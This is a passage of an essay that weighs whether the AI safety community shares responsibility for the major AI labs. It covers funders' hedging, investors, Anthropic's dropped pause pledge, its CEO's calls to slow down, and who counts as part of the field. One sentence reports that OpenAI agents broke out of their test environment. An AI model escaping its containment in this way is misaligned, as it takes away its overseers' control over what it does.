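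Money is also limited. If the campaign costs as much as the lab grant, she has to compare it with a second grant to the lab. If the second grant works as well as the first, the two together would cut the risk by one point, which is more than funding the lab and the campaign would. Splitting the money makes sense if the second lab grant would cut the risk by less than 0.25 points.

A funder who only wants the lowest chance of catastrophe should accept a wider range of outcomes whenever it lowers the average risk. Funding both sides does make her results less extreme, which is why investors often hedge, but that doesn't serve her goal. "We were hedging" is therefore not enough to justify a grant, and she has to believe that each grant did some good, given the other.

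Open Philanthropy published no calculation like this one for the OpenAI grant. It did say that it would often spend a lot for a small chance of a very large impact. It also planned to ask at renewal whether its involvement was helping OpenAI move towards "becoming a positive force for AI safety", so it at least allowed for the possibility that OpenAI wasn't one yet.

### Jaan Tallinn's money

Tallinn invested in DeepMind and Anthropic because he was afraid of AI. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that he put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. He told Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". If a lab is going to raise money anyway, he would rather it came from a shareholder who would speak up about safety.

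By April 2023, he thought that he had failed. He owned part of Anthropic, and a month earlier the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had published the letter asking companies like Anthropic to pause training larger models.

Tallinn has since defended a slightly different policy, roughly that of investing in AI companies and giving the proceeds to AI safety. He says that well-known founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors if he had refused. He also points out that his shares gain value when AI advances quickly, which is when safety work most needs donors. Similarly, a farmer might buy shares in an umbrella company because they pay out in the wet years that ruin his crops.

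This is a more literal hedge than the funder's, and it works only if the investment doesn't speed up AI. It also works badly if AI advances very quickly, because shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Tallinn accepts that he may not be able to turn them into donations in time.

His critics can reply that a respected investor lends a company his reputation as well as his money. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an openly one-sided post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety people sped up AI development by contributing to the labs. If Tallinn's name helped Anthropic recruit worried researchers, an ordinary venture capitalist could not have taken his place. Tallinn thinks it plausible that his name helped but isn't sure that it did. Wei Dai, a computer scientist in the same circles, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly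 because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour.

Tallinn has also conceded that the criticism is fair if he ought to choose a policy for everyone in his position, not just an act for himself. That is close to Derek Parfit's point about sets of acts that together do harm. One worried investor who stays away may change nothing, but if all of them had stayed away, Anthropic would have started with a different reputation.

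I don't think he is guilty of hypocrisy. He explained why he invested, said publicly that the plan hadn't worked, and accepted part of his critics' argument, whereas Wallace's hypocrite avoids such self-criticism. The better charge is that he kept the policy after concluding that its original purpose had failed. His later defence answers that charge only if the money he gives away does more good than his backing did harm, and he admits he is unsure about such questions.

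### Elon Musk's pause

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, is harder to defend. Émile Torres criticizes him for announcing xAI four months after signing the 2023 pause letter, but Musk had already incorporated the company in Nevada in March, the month the letter came out. He therefore can't say that he hoped for a pause, saw it fail and only then decided to compete.

When he launched xAI, Musk said he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. This is the familiar argument that somebody will build AI anyway, and it is consistent with signing the letter.

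Musk may not even have broken the letter's terms. Its signatories asked labs to pause training only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. xAI released its first model that November and admitted that it fell short of GPT-4. But his signature also seems to have required little sacrifice. A six-month pause by the leaders would have given a new company with no model of its own time to catch up, whereas OpenAI or Google would have had to give up something significant.

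Musk took a similar position in September 2026, when he answered Amodei's call for slower progress with "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The article also notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. This is a much weaker proposal than Amodei's, because a company can still use a powerful model it holds back to build the next one.

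Musk's fear of AI is probably real, as he expressed it in private emails long before he had an AI company of his own to promote. His blaming of others does look hypocritical. He has asked his rivals for restraint when he had little to lose by it, and it is hard to find an occasion when he made a sacrifice himself. The charge would be considerably weaker if, for example, xAI delayed a model that was ready to train, or its staff joined the lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

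### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic differs from the other cases because it had made something like a promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a third version without that commitment. Most of its plans are now public goals, and the company says it will grade its own progress towards them.

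Anthropic explained the change by saying that some of its hopes for the policy had not been met. Governments had not followed with strong rules. The company often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

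GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies two further arguments. Anthropic thinks that if it paused alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. It also came to think that the old policy created bad incentives, because a company that must pause when it declares a model dangerous has a reason not to call it dangerous. If so, the pledge was a self-undermining norm, because adopting it made the company less likely to notice when it ought to stop.

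These are respectable reasons for a change of mind. But a change of mind is a weaker defence when someone has made a promise, because we make promises partly so that other people can rely on us after our views have changed. If I promise to help you move house and then decide I no longer feel like it, I am being consistent, but you are still left without the help you were counting on.

Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the rewriting, denies that the company was bound in this way. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that gives his own views, he says that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The old text also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made commitments it couldn't go back on, and he accepts that Anthropic was responsible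 for that impression.

In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it accountable. Another says that people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom. His request for specifics is reasonable, but a company that lets people believe it is bound wrongs them even if the policy's text says otherwise, so it can't rely entirely on the wording.

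Before Anthropic dropped the pledge, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* thought the company was unlikely to pause and that many of its employees hadn't considered the question. The commenter also doubted that the caution those employees expected would be wise, given what other companies were doing. So someone can think Anthropic was right to drop the pledge but wrong to have let people rely on it.

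Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and in *We're Not Ready*, an earlier post about pausing AI, he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One LessWrong commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned the money. His financial interest is a good reason to check his arguments closely, but it can't show that they are wrong. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and notes that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments. So he personally broke no promise, but the company may have, since its obligations don't lapse when it hires new staff.

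### Anthropic's call to slow down

Seven months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about the dangers of later ones was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria.

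If we take him at his word, he changed his mind because the facts changed. He wanted extra time once researchers could use it, and by 2026 they could. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found less generous interpretations from other readers, ranging from marketing before a share sale to a proposal that was far too weak.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a more careful criticism. He believes Amodei is sincere but says Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also complains that the proposals all suit Anthropic and leave the industry to regulate itself. He predicts that outside evaluators with desks at the company will either apply for jobs there or be outmatched by people who earn five times as much.

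Amodei answered some of this in November by proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would let the authorities block a company from training or releasing an unsafe model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. An industry that only wanted to police itself would be unlikely to ask for that. But the share sale was still going ahead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* carries a photograph of Amodei at the Nasdaq on 19 November, ahead of the expected listing.

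Anthropic also took some steps alone. It moved the start of the main training run for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready by then. Amodei wrote that no security incident had forced the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company is also testing a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it for research on making the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is roughly a fifth as long. The shorter wait is consistent with his proposal if he thinks a longer one is safe only when rivals wait too.

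The delay makes February's argument look less complete. Anthropic said then that slowing down alone could hand the lead to less responsible companies, but in November it slowed down alone. If the difference is that a six-week delay is tolerable and an open-ended pause isn't, the company could have kept a limited promise in February, such as a fixed delay whenever its safeguards were late, instead of entirely dropping its commitment to pause.

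Amodei acknowledges the larger difficulty, which is that a leading company has more power to pull its rivals towards good practices, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, though he insists that authoritarian states must not get there first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers those practices badly inadequate. Amodei answers that Anthropic has made the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be. He cites the company's record, including occasions when it gave up revenue or part of its lead, though those sacrifices are stronger evidence that he is serious than that he is right.

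He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The 2023 policy was an attempt to specify in advance which test results would make the company stop. Under his new assurance, stopping depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe at the time.

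## Who counts as part of AI safety, and who answers for what it produced?

Most people in AI safety do research, advise students, organise events or campaign, and have never founded, run or invested in an AI lab. A critic who includes them in the charge has to explain what connects them to Dario Amodei or Jaan Tallinn, while a defender who leaves them out has to explain why that connection doesn't count. Whether the charge applies to them depends largely on who counts as part of the field, which nobody has the authority to decide.

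### Where to draw the boundary

One option is to define the field by what its research aims to do. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the simple view that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. The paper rejects the narrower usage of many people in the field, who reserve the name for work on catastrophes from future systems. On the simple view, a study of racial bias in face recognition is AI safety, so Timnit Gebru, who did well-known work of that kind, belongs to the field she criticises. It would be strange to accuse so broad a field of founding OpenAI.

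Defining the field by what people call themselves gives a very different result. Anthropic describes itself as an AI safety company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to shut such companies down, has often preferred the joke name "AI notkilleveryoneism" because he thought other people had stretched "AI safety" to cover lesser problems. By this test, Anthropic belongs to the field and Yudkowsky only partly does. The charge also becomes simpler, because the question is whether a company meets the standard it advertises.

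Some critics of the leading AI labs have shared funders with those labs, though a shared funder is weak evidence of shared views. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the website LessWrong, and its head, Oliver Habryka, has said he would feel better about a world without the three leading labs. According to an answer in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, most of its money came from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and, in 2022, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Lightcone also owed Tallinn about $16 million for a loan to buy a hotel. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Tallinn had invested in Anthropic.

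People in the field also share places to publish and argue. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia, leaving behind some of academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. Sharing a venue shows that people read one another, but it doesn't make them answerable for one another. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) introduces a special issue of First Monday that carried two of the main critical papers on AI safety, and nobody would hold the writers of one paper responsible for the other.

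| Test of membership | Who is in | What the charge becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the work | Anyone trying to reduce harm from AI, including many critics | Too broad to make sense |
| What people call themselves | Anthropic, and Yudkowsky only reluctantly | A company may fail the standard it advertises |
| Funding | Lightcone, MIRI and, for three years, OpenAI | A few funders backed both sides |
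| Employer | Safety staff at labs and nonprofits | Some people work for companies whose products they fear |
| Shared venues | Whoever posts, reads and replies | Builders and opponents argue with each other |
| Exclusion | Whoever the gatekeepers admit | Opponents kept admitting the builders |

The last test is probably the most revealing, because people can be vague about who belongs to their group until they have to decide whom to let in. Two AI safety organisations have publicly described such decisions.

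### The Lightcone offices

In August 2021, Lightcone opened an office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk and related subjects. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used it, including guests. Rent was $70,000 a month, and food and drink were about $35,000. In January 2023, Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace told users that the office would close in March, and they later published their reasons in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023).

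Habryka had come to doubt that helping this community grow was good for the world. He wrote that its ideas had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that "we" had probably brought advanced AI closer. He thought people worried about AI had made a surprisingly large share of the progress towards it. He offered the innocent explanation that the community attracts intelligent people who are open to strange ideas, but thought it somewhat more likely that thinking about AGI all day makes people better at building it.

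Habryka founded none of these companies, but he counted himself among those who had helped, and he gave up a project partly for that reason.

Pace explained that Lightcone invited people to the office if it respected their work, along with people and organisations "in good standing" in effective altruism and its neighbours. Good standing could mean that many people read their research or that a major funder supported them. Lightcone kept out people whom others would find very unpleasant to work beside, and people who had broken important norms, such as those against lying and sexual assault. None of these criteria concerned building labs. Pace regretted that good standing had dominated his choices for a year, because he thought it let in many people who didn't much care about ethics.

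So even an organisation whose leaders had grave doubts about the labs did not exclude people for building one. This is good evidence that the factions belonged to one social world. But the evidence comes from a single building, and Habryka and Pace wrote soon after FTX collapsed, when many people in effective altruism were wondering what else had gone wrong. Habryka suspected that some of his gloom was ordinary alienation as his community became more professional. One reader asked what OpenAI's founding, more than seven years earlier, had to do with closing an office. The question is fair if the office was only a place to work, but Habryka was deciding whether to keep enlarging the network that he thought had helped to produce OpenAI.

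### A dispute about job advertisements

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that came out of effective altruism, gives careers advice and runs a job board. In July 2024, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that the nonprofit should stop advertising jobs at OpenAI. OpenAI had used non-disclosure agreements against departing staff, two waves of alignment researchers had left, and some of the second wave said they no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. Raemon accepted that a few people with a clear plan and the strength to resist pressure might do good there. But he thought a job board mostly reaches people who know much less about what they are getting into.

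The manager of the job board replied that he, too, had lost confidence in OpenAI and had already limited its listings to information security and direct safety work. Even if OpenAI were reckless, he argued, a security engineer there would still be doing something useful by helping to prevent the theft of its models. He also said that a listing was not an endorsement. Raemon answered that OpenAI could call almost any job "alignment", and asked what evidence would convince 80,000 Hours that a safety job was a sham. The manager said it would be evidence if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year.

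80,000 Hours rewrote its warnings but did not delist the company. Someone else in the discussion under *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* had emailed the staff fourteen months earlier and got nowhere, and noted that the board still carried 33 jobs at Anthropic. (Another post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, complains that some of the lab jobs on the board looked like lobbying or engineering support, with no particular connection to safety.)

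Raemon wanted OpenAI to have some way back into "good standing with the AI Risk community", which implies that in 2024 it still had some standing to lose. He took this for granted, and it is the most telling detail for the heterogeneity objection.

The dispute is weaker evidence that the community caused harm. OpenAI was famous by then and could easily recruit without a charity's help. One commenter argued that if a safety-minded applicant stayed away, somebody less careful would take the job. It is also unclear whether readers took a listing as approval. One participant suggested a survey, and said he would think better of the existing policy if fewer than about a tenth of the job board's users saw listings that way.

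### One community, several positions

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, make the more general claim that several overlapping communities have merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They reached this conclusion by analysing how social and intellectual practices sustain the community in four areas where people in AI safety recruit members and develop ideas: web forums together with careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

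They begin with an imaginary student who joins a reading group on AI risk, spends time on the forums, decides to devote her career to the problem and then takes a job building large language models. She never leaves one group for another. This helps explain how concern about AI can lead someone to work at a lab, and it fits what happened at 80,000 Hours.

But the study's method is better at finding what people share than what divides them. Someone who studies a community through its forums and prizes will mostly meet people who like them. People with the same methods can also reach opposite conclusions, as forecasters do when one puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and another at 90. The study gives good reason to think that AI safety is one community, but much less reason to think that the community has one opinion about labs.

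### How critics lump people together

Critics go wrong when they treat a community as a single mind. The historian Quentin Skinner criticized a related mistake, which he called the "mythology of coherence", in his 1969 essay "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas". Historians make this mistake when they assume that a great thinker must have had a consistent system. When they find a contradiction in Hobbes or Machiavelli, they suppose it can't be real and look for a deeper doctrine that removes it.

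Critics of AI safety do the reverse and point out the contradictions, but they too assume that there ought to be one system. Skinner's warning applies more strongly to them than to the historians he criticized, because those historians were studying a single author. Different people were responsible for what Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 and what Anthropic's investors did in 2021.

Outsiders make this mistake easily. In a 1982 study by Bernadette Park and Myron Rothbart, 90 members of three sororities judged how similar the women in each sorority were, and members saw more variety in their own sorority than outsiders did. People also exaggerate how many members of a group fit its stereotype. Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood reported in 2018 that Americans, on average, thought 32 per cent of Democrats were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, when the true figure was about 6 per cent. They thought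 38 per cent of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2 per cent did. A newspaper reader who has heard of three effective altruists, all of them at AI companies, may overestimate just as badly the share who work at such companies. But these studies can't show that any particular critic is mistaken, and some people who say "we" about the labs, such as Habryka and Daniel Filan, are insiders.

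### The TESCREAL dispute

Gebru and Émile Torres have made the most ambitious attempt to group these people together. They coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements hope to improve or transcend humanity through technology, or to do the most good over a very long future. Gebru and Torres say on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, that much of the drive to build AGI rests on values rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics survive, and that the people building AGI concentrate power while talking of "safety" and "benefiting humanity".

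According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, "The TESCREAL Bundle" traces the connection between eugenics and the pursuit of AGI through transhumanism, starting with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who began the eugenics movement. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, who wrote the paper, recommend that researchers build systems with well-defined purposes rather than try to build AGI.

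Their strongest evidence is that the same people keep turning up. Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg were all on the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, and Bostrom later influenced both effective altruists and longtermists. Torres also tries to explain the deepening divide between AI "boosters" and "doomers" by their common origins in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. If both sides believe superhuman AI will soon decide the future of the universe, they have more in common with each other than with someone who thinks the idea is science fiction.

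James Hughes, a sociologist who has long argued for a social-democratic transhumanism, replied with Eli Sennesh in 2023 that the label treats a politically varied set of movements as something like a conspiracy. Hughes himself fits the label poorly, since he has spent years opposing the libertarians it groups him with.

The best version of this reply is that the history is accurate but does not by itself implicate anyone today. Galton also gave statisticians correlation and regression, but a nurse who fits a regression line today has no reason to apologise for him. A critic therefore has to show that the objectionable part of the inheritance still influences the person she accuses. Globaia, which has published a guide to the seven ideologies, notes that not everyone associated with them holds all the views described, and that the claim is about the ideologies driving the race to AGI. If so,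 the acronym may help historians explain why so many people came to want AGI, but it is a poor way to decide who should answer for OpenAI, because it would include an effective altruist who pays for malaria nets and has never thought much about AI.

### How defenders split people apart

Defenders can make the opposite mistake by defining the field broadly when there is credit to share and narrowly when there is blame. The title of the forum post *The AI people have been right a lot* credits everyone who worried early with the same success. After a scandal at OpenAI or FTX, defenders may describe the same "AI people" as separate individuals who never much liked Sam Altman or Sam Bankman-Fried.

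The credit is open to doubt. A commenter on that post pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had made dangerous AI familiar long ago, and that the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings without the community's help. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) saw the community's influence in an American Senate group's plan for AI, which included a section on guarding against risks. But Frazier also considered it hard to say how much the community had achieved.

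People can also accept praise hypocritically. In *Hypocrisy and Epistemic Injustice*, Carey (2024) gives the example of a celebrity whom everybody admires for giving to charity, but whose real motives are tax loopholes and publicity. Carey is mainly concerned with how such behaviour misleads others about what morality requires, and he thinks ordinary people can collectively do the same through many small pretences. A community that accepted admiration for its foresight but never mentioned the companies it had helped to start would give the public a similarly false picture.

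Still, it is hard to name anyone who says both "we were right about AI" and "the labs had nothing to do with us". Perhaps different people make the two claims. In that case, defenders who seem inconsistent may only be disagreeing with each other, and the critic who accuses them has made the mistake that the heterogeneity objection describes. To show that anybody is splitting, she has to find the same person or organisation making both claims.

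### Credit and blame by the same rule

Both sides should accept that if a kind of contribution earns credit when things turn out well, the same kind of contribution earns a share of the blame when they turn out badly.

In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The claim isn't absurd. If Yudkowsky's admirers credit his warnings with the caution of the lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026, then by the same reasoning his warnings also helped bring about the labs. His admirers can accept both conclusions, or hold that a writer isn't responsible for what readers do and give up the credit too.

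The rule also applies to critics. Torres, who blames Yudkowsky's writings for drawing founders to AI, should credit the same writings with whatever restraint those founders have shown. Critics can still legitimately argue about how much each effect matters, for instance by claiming that the restraint was trivial compared with the race.

The rule gives a sensible result for a graduate student who joined the field in 2024. She had no part in founding OpenAI, so she owes no apology for it, and she also can't boast of having been right in 2010.

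The rule gives a worse result when people could not have foreseen what happened. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, unequivocally condemned an attack by someone who had drawn on the same "doomer" canon that inspired Altman to found OpenAI. Suppose PauseAI's leaflets persuade one reader to write to his senator and another to commit a crime. The campaign can take some credit for the letter, because it asked people to write to senators. It called for no violence, so blaming it equally for the crime would be harsh. The rule should therefore apply only to results that people intended or could reasonably have expected.

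Most of us don't treat good and bad side effects alike. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent of people said the chairman had done so intentionally, but only 23 per cent said he had helped intentionally when it benefited the environment. We seem to blame people for harm they knowingly allow, but praise them only for good they were trying to do. That makes the rule, if anything, too lenient on founders who knew the risk of a race. It still works as a test of consistency, because anyone who claims more credit than blame for the same kind of act should be able to explain the difference.

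### Responsibility without a group agent

On Fraser's view, AI safety doesn't have to be an agent for any of this to matter, because a group can be responsible without being one. She uses the example of climbers who together wear away a mountain path to answer people who say that we must treat society as an agent if we want to hold it responsible for climate change.

Hedahl (2013), in *The collective fallacy*, argues that a group's ability to act intentionally doesn't make it a moral agent with respect to what it did, though people commonly assume it does. He argues that some groups can act together while lacking the full moral agency of their members. So even if all of AI safety had founded OpenAI together, we would still have to ask separately who was answerable for it.

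Fraser doesn't say what an individual climber should do. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young addressed that problem in her 2006 article "Responsibility and Global Justice: A Social Connection Model", using the example of people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. They haven't beaten or underpaid anyone, so it seems wrong to blame them as we would a cruel factory owner. But they take part in the arrangements that produce the injustice, so Young concluded that they share a responsibility to work with others to change those arrangements. This responsibility concerns what they do next and doesn't mean they are to blame for the past.

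Young argues that how much a person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that could act. In AI safety, 80,000 Hours had some power because it could choose which jobs to advertise. A well-paid safety researcher at a lab benefits from the arrangement and has colleagues to act with. A student who reads LessWrong has little power and benefits little, so he doesn't have to do much beyond thinking carefully about where to work. This seems fairer than blaming the whole field or blaming only the people who founded companies.

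Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), that responsibility can't always be about the future. If I ought to act this year and don't, next year I can be blamed for it. Her point seems right, and it applies to people in AI safety who had concluded by 2017 that the labs were making the world more dangerous. Someone who mistakenly welcomed OpenAI in 2015 may deserve no blame for that, but she is harder to excuse if she later changed her mind, had some influence and still did nothing for years.

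### What the opponents owed

Opponents of the labs probably had a duty to at least say so in public. Silence left newcomers with the impression that the field approved. Public objections also worked better than private ones at 80,000 Hours, where an email achieved little and an open argument led to new warnings within weeks. But Habryka, the head of LessWrong, reported that influential people had asked him to delete posts saying that OpenAI didn't take alignment seriously, or to act against the people who wrote them, without first trying to answer the arguments. Given such pressure, it would be unfair to expect a junior researcher to make the same criticism.

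It is less clear that opponents should have refused money from people who also funded labs. If Lightcone had turned down Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, it would hardly have affected the labs, and the website where many people criticised them might have struggled to survive. Refusal makes more sense when the money buys silence or approval, but it doesn't seem to have bought either from Habryka, who took the money and went on criticising the labs.

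Opponents could also have excluded the builders, at least from free help such as job advertisements and office space. *casebash's Shortform* suggests a reasonable way to draw the line. Organisations that forecast or test AI need staff who hold a range of opinions and can share information freely. This arrangement breaks down if someone learns from colleagues who are trying to make AI safe and then leaves to profit from speeding up AI development. On this approach, people would lose their standing for abusing their colleagues' trust rather than for their opinions about labs.

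Some people think there has been too much exclusion already. The LessWrong post *Hot take*, written after the alignment researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complains that the movement keeps splitting into sects, each determined to stay pure. Its examples include Leike's departure, Paul Christiano's earlier one, the founding of Anthropic and a proposal to blacklist whoever had decided to give OpenAI $30 million. The blogger calls these legitimate responses to danger but thinks they do more harm than good, because nobody can influence AI without money, computing power and a position at a leading company. A DeepMind employee replied that METR had influenced the company. METR tests AI models from outside the labs and grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Another commenter thought that wide disagreement was natural in such a young field and that having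 less of it would not be an improvement.

The post also predicted that Anthropic would lose relevance for lack of computing power, but by 2026 Anthropic was among the three companies racing hardest. This counts against the prediction but gives some support to the complaint. The post's examples mix two different kinds of separation. Christiano's departure eventually gave the field an organisation that could check the labs, while the departure of Anthropic's founders gave it another lab. If opponents had kept OpenAI off a job board or out of an office, they would not have added a competitor to the race. The worst effect of the field's quarrels, a new competitor, is therefore not an argument against those measures.
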